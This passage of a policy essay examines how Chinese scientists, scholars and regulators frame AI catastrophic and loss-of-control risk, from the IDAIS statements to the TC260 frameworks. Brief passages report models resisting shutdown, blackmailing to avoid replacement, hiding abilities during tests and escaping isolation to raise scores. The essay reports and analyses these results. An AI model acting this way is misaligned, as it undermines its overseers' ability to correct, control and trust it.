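Most of the Beijing red lines concerned what a system is able to do, which a laboratory can test before release, while the later Shanghai lines concerned actions that a system must never take. Such actions leave evidence that an inspector from another country might check, but perhaps only after the damage is done. More testing also gives less reassurance if models can deceive their testers. Monitoring after release helps a little, since a model that behaves well only under examination may misbehave when it detects no monitoring. Safe design would help more,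 but nobody yet knew how to do it for the most capable systems.

In 2023, the Oxford signatories called for AI to be kept under human control, but Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes the Shanghai text as the first global call to do so.

Xue and Fu signed for a third time and Gao for the first. Zeng is not on the list, but this probably means little, since he continued to warn of catastrophe elsewhere. Two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Of the 32 signatories, 15 worked for Chinese organisations, up from four on the Oxford statement.

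### London, April 2026

The London statement was mainly about people misusing AI. The participants recommended that states recognise the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing it. They expected people with very few resources to acquire some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly. They mentioned loss of control once, in the closing paragraph, as one of the later dangers of which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

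The participants recommended that governments strengthen hospitals, power grids and water systems against attack, and learn to test models themselves. Governments and developers should together set thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. The participants wanted these thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Verified defenders would get early access to powerful models so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

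For biology, the participants' immediate priority was compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also proposed filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models. Users can download these models' weights and remove their trained refusals, but restoring knowledge a model never learned takes more work. The participants admitted that filtering would only slow proliferation.

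Unlike the Beijing text, the London text does not contain the phrase "red line". In 2024 the group said that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In 2026 it reported that some frontier systems could execute operations that had once taken specialists weeks. This crossed the Beijing line only if the systems could do it without a person directing them, in which case they and all their copies should have been shut down under the Oxford rule. The participants did not say whether the line had been crossed, and asked for tests, delays and identity checks.

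They may have concluded that it was too late to ban this ability, and they may also have wanted demands that Washington and Beijing could accept within months. Asking two rivals to cooperate against criminals and terrorists is easier than asking either to stop building its most capable systems. The London text contains little about cyberattacks by states.

Tsinghua's accounts of the meeting name only computer scientists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell, and mentions governance experts without naming any. These accounts therefore don't establish whether Xue or Fu signed.

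### The same statement in two languages

The Oxford statement's warning is stronger in Chinese than in English, so it was not toned down for domestic readers. The English version reads that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese reads 将对全人类构成生存性风险, "will pose an existential risk to all humanity". In the English, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross a red line, whereas in the Chinese they must (必须) do so to obtain approval. The Chinese is vaguer only on economics, where it translates the technical term "global public good" as 全球的共同利益, "a common interest of the world". The Chinese version of the Venice statement uses the standard term, 全球公共产品.

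Some of the changes do soften the text. The Venice signatories wrote in English that many experts expect AI systems at or above human intelligence to arrive "imminently", while the Chinese version has only 更快, "sooner" than in the coming decades. The London versions, which Tsinghua AIR printed one after the other, differ even in their numbers. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命).

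The English and Chinese texts of the London statement define non-state actors differently, which could matter in a negotiation. An English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权的行为者). A private company that breaks into foreign networks on a government's orders is a non-state actor under the English wording but not the Chinese, so the Chinese version of the promise to prevent such attacks would not cover it.

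These differences have no consistent direction, and they look more like hurried translation than a policy of telling Chinese readers something else. But because of them, two people can sign the same statement and agree to slightly different things.

### What the signatories say by themselves

The signatories' own statements in Chinese are better evidence of their views than the joint statements, since nobody else had to agree to the wording. In his *People's Daily* interview, Xue ranked loss of control above the other risks, which is consistent with the Beijing and Shanghai statements. But he did not list extinction as a separate category, and the official proposals discussed in the interview do not include a power to halt training or international audits that could close markets.

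Xue's remarks in English show a similar emphasis. In April 2026 he and Zeng spoke at Senator Bernie Sanders's meeting on Capitol Hill, which I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads, described as a joint warning about potential existential risks. Zeng spoke of catastrophe there, but even MIRI, which looks for quotations expressing worry about AI, quoted only Xue's remark that agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". MIRI also writes that Xue, Zeng and Yao have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but in that passage it quotes only Yao.

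Zeng's own statements closely match the texts he signed, though on superintelligence his statements are often more alarming. The one apparent conflict is that in May 2023 he called existing models only seemingly intelligent, and five months later he signed a text warning that such models might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. He could believe both, because a model can give someone dangerous instructions without having a mind.

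Gao's case is harder to judge because he usually writes about how AI affects states and world politics, a somewhat different subject from deceptive models. His name is on the 2023 paper, the *Science* article and the Shanghai statement, so he at least kept signing after the first.

Xue probably accepts that losing control of AI is a danger, but the evidence that he expects extinction is weak because it consists mostly of sentences he signed with two dozen other people. Tsinghua has given the statements some institutional support by publishing complete Chinese translations of the *Science* article and of the Venice and London statements on its own websites, so they were not meant only for foreign readers. However, the Venice notice is labelled as a reprint from the organisers' social media account, so it shows that the institute was willing to publish the text but not that it had considered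 every line.

### A small circle of signatories

An obvious objection to the lists is that the same few people sign every statement. The table shows the four governance scholars alongside the two Chinese conveners.

| Signatory | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Fu Ying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
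| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Gao Qiqi | No | No | No | Yes | Not named |
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Lists differ | Yes | Yes |

Zhang attended the Venice meeting. An IDAIS page hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI lists him as a signatory, but the organisers' main list does not include him.

Chinese governance scholars gave ten signatures at the first four meetings, but these came from only four people, so counting signatures makes the view look more than twice as common as counting people does. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and they have little reason to invite a scholar who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy or an American marketing device. An attendee who disagreed could leave without signing, and nobody would know. The signatories are also colleagues. According to Tsinghua SPPM's notice on the *Science*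 article, Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute and Zhang Ya-Qin sits on it.

These objections are fair, and they mean the statements cannot be used to estimate how many Chinese scholars fear a catastrophe. They are weaker for computer scientists and companies, where the signatories change more from meeting to meeting. Some people who have never signed have voiced similar fears. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told the World AI Conference that July that systems in charge of their own training might develop beyond human control. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety or governance of frontier AI.

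Defenders of the statements can reply that these particular people advise the government. Xue advises the State Council, Fu was a vice minister, and Xue, Zeng and Yao help to lead CnAISDA. At the same conference an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said publicly that institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Defenders who make this argument concede that the group is unrepresentative and claim instead that it is influential, which needs its own evidence.

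The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in July 2025, includes emergency response, shared platforms for safety tests that countries would recognise mutually, and more spending on safety research. All of these resemble the Venice proposals of September 2024. This doesn't prove that the proposals influenced the plan, since European and American officials were discussing much the same measures. Concordia AI also found no clear mechanism for carrying out the plan.

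CAICT is a less encouraging case. In the same week that the names of two of its staff appeared on the Shanghai statement, it helped release an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. These commit signatories to preventing risks in "frontier fields" but do not define those risks or include any red lines.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, several of whose researchers have signed IDAIS statements, published a framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines and earlier warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. This is close to what the Beijing and Venice signatories had asked for, although no regulator required it.

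The best evidence of influence on China's top leaders came in July 2026, when Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the speech, identified it as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The contributor doubted that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about models with goals of their own, because Party theorists seem to use "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

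## 2024: existential risk enters Chinese policy writing

In 2024, two Fudan University scholars who were not among the usual signatories of joint statements published an article on existential risk in a Chinese journal. That September, a Chinese standards committee described AI escaping human control in official guidance for the first time.

Chinese writers had discussed the subject before 2024. In *人工智能风险研究* (2020), Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, treated strong AI (roughly AGI) as the major AI risk of the future. He thought existing governance methods would largely fail to contain it, because ethical constraints do not hold, companies do not police themselves and innovators recognise no forbidden areas. He proposed a new academic field devoted to AI risk. Most of the articles from 2024 and 2025 are by scholars of international relations, law and public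 policy, who ask what the state should do.

### The Fudan paper

*Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Zhang, 2024) is a five-page paper in a technical journal run by a research institute of the China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. Yao Xu works at Fudan's Development Institute, and Zhang Ao was then at Fudan's school of international relations and public affairs.

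First, existential risk depends on the arrival of AGI or even superintelligence, and obstacles to that remain (仍有阻碍). In the English abstract, these are "significant obstacles", which sounds more reassuring than the Chinese.

The condition is too strict, and someone who waits for AGI before worrying may wait too long. A terrorist designing a pathogen does not need a model that matches people at most intellectual tasks. To escape control, a system needs to plan ahead and outwit its supervisors, which it could do while remaining poor at much else.

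In the second step, Yao and Zhang write that existential risk at present stems mostly from 目标偏差, goals that deviate from what people intended, and has already caused social problems involving algorithms and employment. This is the Western idea of misalignment. For instance, a video platform's algorithm set to maximise viewing time may promote whatever makes people angry. Employment fits the idea less well, because a company that replaces its clerks with software usually gets what it wanted, and the conflict is between the company and its clerks.

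The second step also seems to contradict the first, because present harms cannot be existential risks if existential risk depends on AGI, which does not exist. The word "stratification" (分层) in the title suggests that the same fault does limited damage in weak systems and unlimited damage in strong ones, which would reconcile the two steps. Western writers on existential risk would not usually apply the term to biased algorithms or lost jobs, but Yao and Zhang use it for both limited and unlimited damage.

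Layering the risks is useful in policy writing because an official who regards superintelligence as science fiction can still act on the lower layers. But a government that has cleaned up its recommendation algorithms might believe it has addressed extinction risk. A system that deceives its testers is a different problem from one given a crude target, and experience with crude targets may not help much with deception.

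The third step is the end point (终局), which "is thought" (被认为) to be possible human extinction. With this wording, Yao and Zhang report the view without quite adopting it. They list changes in the form of war and in the environment and climate among the ways AI could lead to extinction. In the *Science* article of that May, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi and their co-authors had attributed the danger of extinction to systems that escape control. War is a more familiar subject for scholars of international relations, and it can kill people whether or not AI systems have goals of their own.

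Yao and Zhang end with remedies, starting with coordinating development and security, a standard phrase of the Chinese leadership. They also call for combining regulation with technical safeguards, cooperating internationally on safety, and closing the governance gap between developed and developing countries. The abstract mentions no pause, licence or red line.

There is a good argument for closing the gap in countries' capacity to govern AI. A country that cannot test models or investigate accidents is a weak point for everyone, and governments that had no part in writing the rules have little reason to enforce them. Closing the gap in AI itself puts powerful systems in more hands, which helps poorer economies but also creates more places where something can go wrong. Closing either gap does little about a catastrophe that starts in a leading laboratory, and most of those laboratories are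 in the United States and China.

In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, an essay for the state weekly *Beijing Review*, Yao (2025) again proposed pairing development with security as the remedy. The summary on Fudan's website describes the danger as "disorderly development" (无序发展), a much milder phrase than extinction. *Beijing Review* is written for foreigners, so here too the Chinese text for specialists was more alarming.

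### Other scholars' borrowings

In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"), Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, asks readers to imagine an AI "Chernobyl accident". He criticizes Chinese research for treating AI as an ordinary social risk and focusing only on managing the process that leads to harm and the result. He wants regulators to look also at who creates the risk and how the damage continues afterwards.

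Weng's method is 底线思维, "bottom-line thinking", a Party phrase for planning around the worst outcome. He proposes three kinds of safeguard:

- transparency about algorithms, data flows and people's dealings with machines, so that investigators can establish responsibility after an accident;
- prevention, through safety thresholds, design for the worst case and spare capacity in case a part fails;
- measures to stop energy consumption, "ethical debts" and social breakdown from being passed on to later generations.

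The second group is ordinary safety engineering and would suit a laboratory anywhere. The metaphor limits how bad the worst case can be, though, because after Chernobyl the Soviet authorities could still evacuate the area and enclose the reactor. Transparency meant to help investigators also assumes that people will be left to investigate. Weng's worst case is therefore closer to catastrophic risk than to existential risk, although he takes it seriously enough to design for it in advance.

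Su and Jia published their criticism of nuclear analogies in the same summer. They identify two errors: treating AI and nuclear technology as alike because both are "disruptive", and viewing the world through the Cold War, as though only two powers mattered. The first criticism is relevant to Weng, because a model, unlike a reactor, does not stay where engineers built it. But Su and Jia mainly object to copying the international control of nuclear weapons. Their argument does not count against worst-case design, which engineers also use for bridges.

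Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, worked more directly with Western proposals. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) notes that philosophers call the danger an "existential problem", social scientists "ontological risk" and natural scientists "catastrophic risk". Yang then reviews four scientific remedies for catastrophic risk, including Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI" and superalignment. Scientist AI would explain the world without acting in it, and Yang reports that many people find the idea too idealistic. Superalignment is research on keeping systems more capable than people aligned with human intentions, and Yang thinks it has a solid logical foundation.

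Two months later Yang published *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China*, one of the country's leading journals. The paper criticises an assumption behind much of this debate, that narrow AI develops smoothly into AGI and then superintelligence. On that view, programmable computers, machine learning, deep learning and models trained to follow instructions are among the rungs of a ladder. Yang compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked without splitting, with one crack where a tool becomes an agent and another where a superintelligent agent becomes a knower in its own right.

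If Yang is correct, Yao and Zhang's layers are less secure, since they assume that a single fault grows along one line from biased algorithms to extinction. Cracks would also make forecasts less reliable, because neither slow nor fast progress up the ladder would prove how close superintelligence is. Yang, Cao and colleagues later devoted a whole Fudan report to the subject, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026).

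Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led one of the two groups that have drafted model AI laws. In a journal essay summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, he rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He cites leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and he wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

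Unlike the pause demanded in the 2023 open letter, Zhou's power to suspend training would go unused until something triggered it, so it wouldn't burden the industry in the meantime. But a government can only suspend the training of a dangerous system if it learns about the training in time, and companies have reasons not to report their own problems. Zhou's wider law would help because it would cover systems from design to retirement, though he admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

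Others refuse to take sides. Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, contrasts superalignment with effective accelerationism, the Western movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and hopes that a new humanism will take people beyond both utopia and doomsday. The idea is attractive, but it does not help regulators estimate how likely doomsday is.

### Why loss of control ranks below present harms

Brian Tse of Concordia AI says in Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The clearest Chinese account of the priorities is a November 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which scored each risk on its severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

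CAICT gave high priority to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which it considered likely but not very severe. It rated loss of control over a self-aware AGI "medium-low" because it considered this extremely severe but unlikely soon, given the immature technology. It still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for that risk.

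Insurers and safety engineers often compare risks by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 90% chance each year of chatbot leaks that cost China 10 billion yuan, and that a loss of control over AI would cost 140 trillion yuan, roughly a year of the country's output.

| Risk (illustrative) | Chance in one year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
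|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot data leaks | 90% | 10 billion yuan | 9 billion yuan |
| Loss of control, low guess | 1 in 100,000 | 140 trillion yuan | 1.4 billion yuan |
| Loss of control, higher guess | 1 in 10,000 | 140 trillion yuan | 14 billion yuan |

CAICT's ranking of the two risks is right on the low guess and wrong on the higher one, because the risks are equal when the yearly chance of losing control is about one in 15,600. Nobody can distinguish a yearly chance of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000 for an event that has never happened, so nobody can say whether the ranking is right.

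Which risk should come first also depends on how far ahead the ministry is looking. Suppose the chance of losing control starts at the low guess and doubles every year as systems improve. The expected loss is then 1.4 billion yuan in the first year, 2.8 billion in the second, 5.6 billion in the third and 11.2 billion in the fourth, when it exceeds the expected loss from data leaks. A ministry drawing up next year's budget can reasonably put the leaks first, but one deciding whether to fund research that will take five years should not.

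The best defence of CAICT's order is that money should go where it prevents the most harm, which may not be where the expected loss is largest. A billion yuan that prevented a third of the damage from data leaks would save 3 billion. The same amount spent on control research would save 1.4 billion, even on the higher guess, if it cut the chance of disaster by a tenth. It might well save less, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

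CAICT's third variable, technological maturity, makes sense if it refers to the safeguards. But if it refers to the dangerous technology, doubt that AGI is close lowers the assessed risk of loss of control twice.

The illustration values the loss from a catastrophe at one year's output, which is far too little for extinction. But if the assumed loss is large enough, any probability above zero puts the risk first, and a government would have to give the same priority to every disaster anyone could imagine. At some point it has to judge which scenarios are credible, and it cannot do that by multiplying probability by loss.

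In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) observed that global attention had moved from broad risks to the concrete ones that hold back industry. It conceded that companies find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as job displacement or the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons. If so, the probability of loss of control must be even harder to calculate.

The same report describes tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's model o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs. It also mentions an Anthropic model that used blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario in which it faced shutdown. These results show that such behaviour is possible in a laboratory, but nobody can turn them into a yearly probability of catastrophe.

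Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, associates risks that are hard to identify with complex interactions and slow, indirect effects. Such risks may look unlikely only because they leave few traces, and a ranking that gives more weight to visible harms will tend to put them too low. Qi also expects trouble when states judge the same risk differently, because some will be less willing than others to cooperate and take precautions. A government that puts loss of control near the top of its list could face this problem in talks with one that has adopted CAICT's ranking.

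### The official wording, 2024 to 2026

China's AI Safety Governance Framework includes, among the risks of AI, a system that tries to seize control from people. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, partly to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project. The framework separates risks inherent in AI from those that arise from its use, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) explains.

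*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) includes a Reuters comparison of the framework's first two versions. In version 1.0, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with people for control. Version 2.0 (September 2025) keeps almost all of this, but the process now begins with "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", as translated by Jiang in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025).

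The leap matters for policy because the milestones that Xue, Gao and their co-authors proposed in *Science* work only if models pass them one at a time and someone is monitoring the models. A system that jumped past several at once would leave regulators no time to respond.

Version 2.0 also added a principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control", and a third category of risks, derivative risks, which spread from AI into society. The committee suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

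TC260 was less confident in shutdown switches a year later, when it released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework describes models that refused an instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and intruded into real external systems to improve their scores. The framework classes this conduct as an inherent risk of models, alongside familiar faults such as invented facts, but still classes escape from human control as a derivative risk.

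In the preface, the drafters state that AI has already shown 自我递归提升的自加速态势, "a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement". They call for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. In 2024 they described the danger only as a future possibility that they could not rule out, but by 2026 they treated parts of it as already present. This weakens the argument that addressing loss of control can wait because it is unlikely to happen soon.

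Two experts explained version 2.0 to Chinese readers. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, which he called a "major leap". Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the new principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer quote him as saying that the framework had brought AI's possible "existential risks" into policy considerations. His examples were weapons of mass destruction and AI whose behaviour becomes uncontrollable. Reuters found a reference to "AI breaking loose" in an interpretation on the regulator's site.

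These readings go further than the committee's own words. A regulator is unlikely to publish an interpretation that it rejects, so the readings show that officials accept talk of human survival. But experts who explain a new document also have some reason to make it sound important. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave a more sober reading of version 3.0. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an item from the state broadcaster CCTV, Wen said the main change was that agents' behaviour in the virtual world now spills over into the physical one. The item quotes nothing from Wen about survival or extinction.

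No version of the framework is binding. Wen expects regulators to use it as a yardstick (标尺) when they supervise companies, and Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards only four months after version 1.0. They also caution that the second version lists nearly 30 risks, and that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They write that Beijing fears AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". This would give Party officials a reason to take the danger more seriously, though Hong gives a different reason.

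Promoting innovation remains the "first priority" (第一要务) in version 3.0, though the committee gives development and security equal weight, much as Yao and Zhang did. Regulators are to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. They therefore don't have to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, which avoids CAICT's difficulty with probabilities. But the scheme suits products better than experiments. A powerful model still in training has no users and no application, so it would score highly only on intelligence, at the stage when Zhou would want the State Council to be able to stop it.

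## AI catastrophe as a problem of global public goods and a shared future

A State Council order could stop a dangerous training run in China but not one in California. If an AI system escaped human control in either place, people in both would be in danger. Several Chinese scholars therefore describe protection against AI catastrophe as a global public good, or as a task that follows from humanity's shared future. Chinese officials use the same terms, but often with a different meaning.

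### Zhao Tingyang's argument for a world order

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang argued for a world-level answer to superintelligence in 2018, five years before China had an international AI initiative. Zhao works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and is best known for a theory of world order named after the old Chinese word *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven". The Berggruen Institute's profile *Tingyang Zhao* presents the theory as an alternative to Kant's plan for perpetual peace.

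Jeffrey Ding, in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, summarised Zhao's long essay of 2018 for English readers and asked in the headline whether he was the Chinese Bostrom, after Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Zhao had four worries about the near future: the choices self-driving cars would face, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. He treated superintelligence separately, as an existential risk, and set three conditions for safety:

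- energy so plentiful, perhaps from very efficient solar power, that people and a superintelligence would not compete for it;
- a kind of bomb in the system's design that destroys it if it tries to change its own program;
- a new kind of politics, the *tianxia* system.

Zhao developed the argument in a 2022 book. In the review *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Xuejian Zhou explains that Zhao thinks present systems are no rival to people because they are still Turing machines, which follow rules and cannot reason about themselves. A "super Turing machine" with self-consciousness and free will could rewrite its own program and society's norms to suit its needs. If it also invented a universal language equal to human speech, it could redefine every other program in that language. People would no longer make the rules. Zhao calls this problem "de-existence", which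 seems to cover both extinction and a world where people survive without deciding anything.

Zhao turns to politics because someone has to make AI developers install the bomb. He thinks those with capital and power will not restrain themselves, and that only a *tianxia* system, with global authority to limit dangerous conduct anywhere, could manage the world's technological risks.

The first weak point is self-consciousness. Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi and their co-authors in *Science* thought that a system with an unwanted goal and the ability to plan could be dangerous whether or not it was aware of itself. If they are right, a government that waited for signs of consciousness could miss the danger. The second is the bomb, which must go off when the system tries to modify itself. Developers increasingly use AI to modify and improve AI, so the trigger would have to distinguish permitted changes from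 forbidden ones. A system able to rewrite itself might also disable the trigger first. Plentiful energy would remove one reason for conflict but leave others, such as the system's interest in not being switched off.

Zhao's last step depends on his view of international politics. In *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* he calls the present world a "non-world" and a "Hobbesian chaos", because no universally accepted institution governs it. On this view, a treaty on AI is only a promise that nobody can enforce. But states do sometimes keep demanding agreements without a common ruler, as when they phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Cheating on AI could be more dangerous, though, because a country that cheated a little on ozone did only a little harm, while one escaped AI system might be enough for a disaster. A working world authority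 would be safer, but it would take far longer to create than a superintelligence might, and nothing in Zhao's theory protects people in the meantime. He might answer that this is a reason to delay building superintelligence. The title of a later essay of his, in a collection by Chinese scientists and philosophers that the Berggruen Institute put together, calls the unlimited progress of technology a gamble.

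Foreign readers also suspect that "all under heaven" means an order with China at the top. *All under Heaven* (Zarrow, 2025) notes that English translators have often found it convenient to translate the term as "kingdom" or "empire", in effect China. Zhao, however, uses it to mean a system that has no outsiders and belongs to no single country. *Berlin debates* (Zhao, Feger and colleagues) records a November 2019 discussion in Berlin where philosophers questioned him about the system's logical basis, equality and democracy, human rights, and his use of game theory. A reader can reject Zhao's politics and still accept that superintelligence poses a problem no state can solve alone.

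His alarm is not typical of Chinese philosophers. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, published in Noema, Song explains why some of them worry less than their Western colleagues. She writes that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans in a supreme position in the universe or treat people and nature as competitors. Someone brought up on these ideas may find the loss of human supremacy less shocking. But that is no reason to worry less about being killed, and it does not help a government decide what to do.

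### The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

The official documents instead reach the world level by keeping sovereign states as they are and calling on the United Nations to bring them together. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), in *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), a report from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, cite the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 only for its support for an international AI governance body within the UN framework. They see it, together with China's aid programmes, as evidence that China can speak for developing countries. The General Assembly then adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which 143 states sponsored or supported.

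The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has 13 proposals and covers safety in much more detail. Concordia AI lists among its measures mutually recognised tests and emergency response, which resemble those in the Venice statement, as well as a global framework for sharing information about threats, systems for tracing misuse, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The plan also called on the UN to start its planned scientific panel and global dialogue on AI governance soon. According to Yao Xu and colleagues, the panel now has 40 members, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

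The central government did not issue the plan directly, and no ministry is publicly responsible for carrying it out. At the World AI Conference, where the plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The vice foreign minister invited other countries to help design it. The organisation's three announced goals were to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and coordinate governance. Concordia AI found few details and no timetable.

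Yao Xu and colleagues treat the Action Plan as the start of a new phase, in which governments and institutions move from principles to mechanisms and projects. They say safety remains the bottom line, but building capacity, spreading benefits and putting AI to use in industry have become more prominent. A scholar who builds on the plan may therefore be writing about loss of control or about data centres in Laos.

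### Two things with one name

The scientists who signed the 2024 Venice statement called AI *safety* a global public good, while Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that *AI* itself should be an international public good. Economists define a public good as one that nobody can be excluded from and that isn't used up when people benefit from it. Protection from a runaway system meets both tests, since no country can be saved from human extinction while others are left out, and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. A published method for testing models also meets them.

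AI only partly meets the two tests for a public good. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can copy the file without taking it from anyone else. Computing power fails both tests, because a chip doing one country's work cannot do another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse to share it. Chatbot subscriptions exclude people who do not pay. When Yao Xu and colleagues propose that richer countries supply computing power as a "public good", they mean something closer to aid. There may be good reasons for that aid, but they do not come from the theory of public goods.

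### A worked example

The theory explains why countries that all want a benefit may still fail to produce it. Suppose that China and the United States can each spend 3 units on safety research, and that each country's research is worth 2 units to each of them. If both pay, each receives 4 and spends 3, a gain of 1. If only China pays, it receives 2 and spends 3, a loss of 1, while the United States gains 2 without spending anything. In each cell of the table, China's result comes first.

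| Research that protects both | US pays | US does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| China pays | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| China does not pay | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

China is better off by 1 if it does not pay, whatever the United States does, and the same is true of the United States. Both therefore free-ride, although they would prefer the top left cell, where both pay. Trust does not solve this, because a government certain that the other would contribute would still keep its money. The solution is to change the payoffs, for example through a joint fund in which each pays only if the other does, or a penalty for those who stay out.

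Now suppose the danger is a system that escapes human control, and each of two countries gives up 3 units of benefit if it holds back from building one. Because a single escaped system threatens everyone, the countries are protected only if both hold back, and that protection is worth 4 units to each.

| Restraint that works only if both act | US holds back | US carries on |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
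| China carries on | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

China does best to hold back if the United States does, but loses 3 if it holds back alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. This is a problem of mutual assurance, in which proof that the other side is holding back matters more than punishment.

How likely American restraint must be before China should also hold back depends on the stakes. If China gains 1 unit when both countries hold back and loses 3 when it holds back alone, restraint is worthwhile when the probability of American restraint is above 75%. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth 300 units, China gains 297 when both hold back and still loses 3 when it holds back alone, so the probability only needs to be above 1%. This calculation is too favorable to restraint because it leaves out what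 China would lose by falling behind. If a country that holds back alone also loses 97 units of wealth or power to its rival, the required probability rises to about 25%.

This analysis assumes that carrying on alone brings no reward. A leader who is confident that the company can control its system may expect a reward of 2 for being the only one to build it. If that 2 replaces the 0 for the country that carries on while the other holds back, the second table becomes a case of free-riding, because carrying on is better whatever the rival does. Disagreement about the risk therefore matters for cooperation, since two governments with the same interests may face different problems if one of them thinks control is easy.

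### Which problem the scholars see

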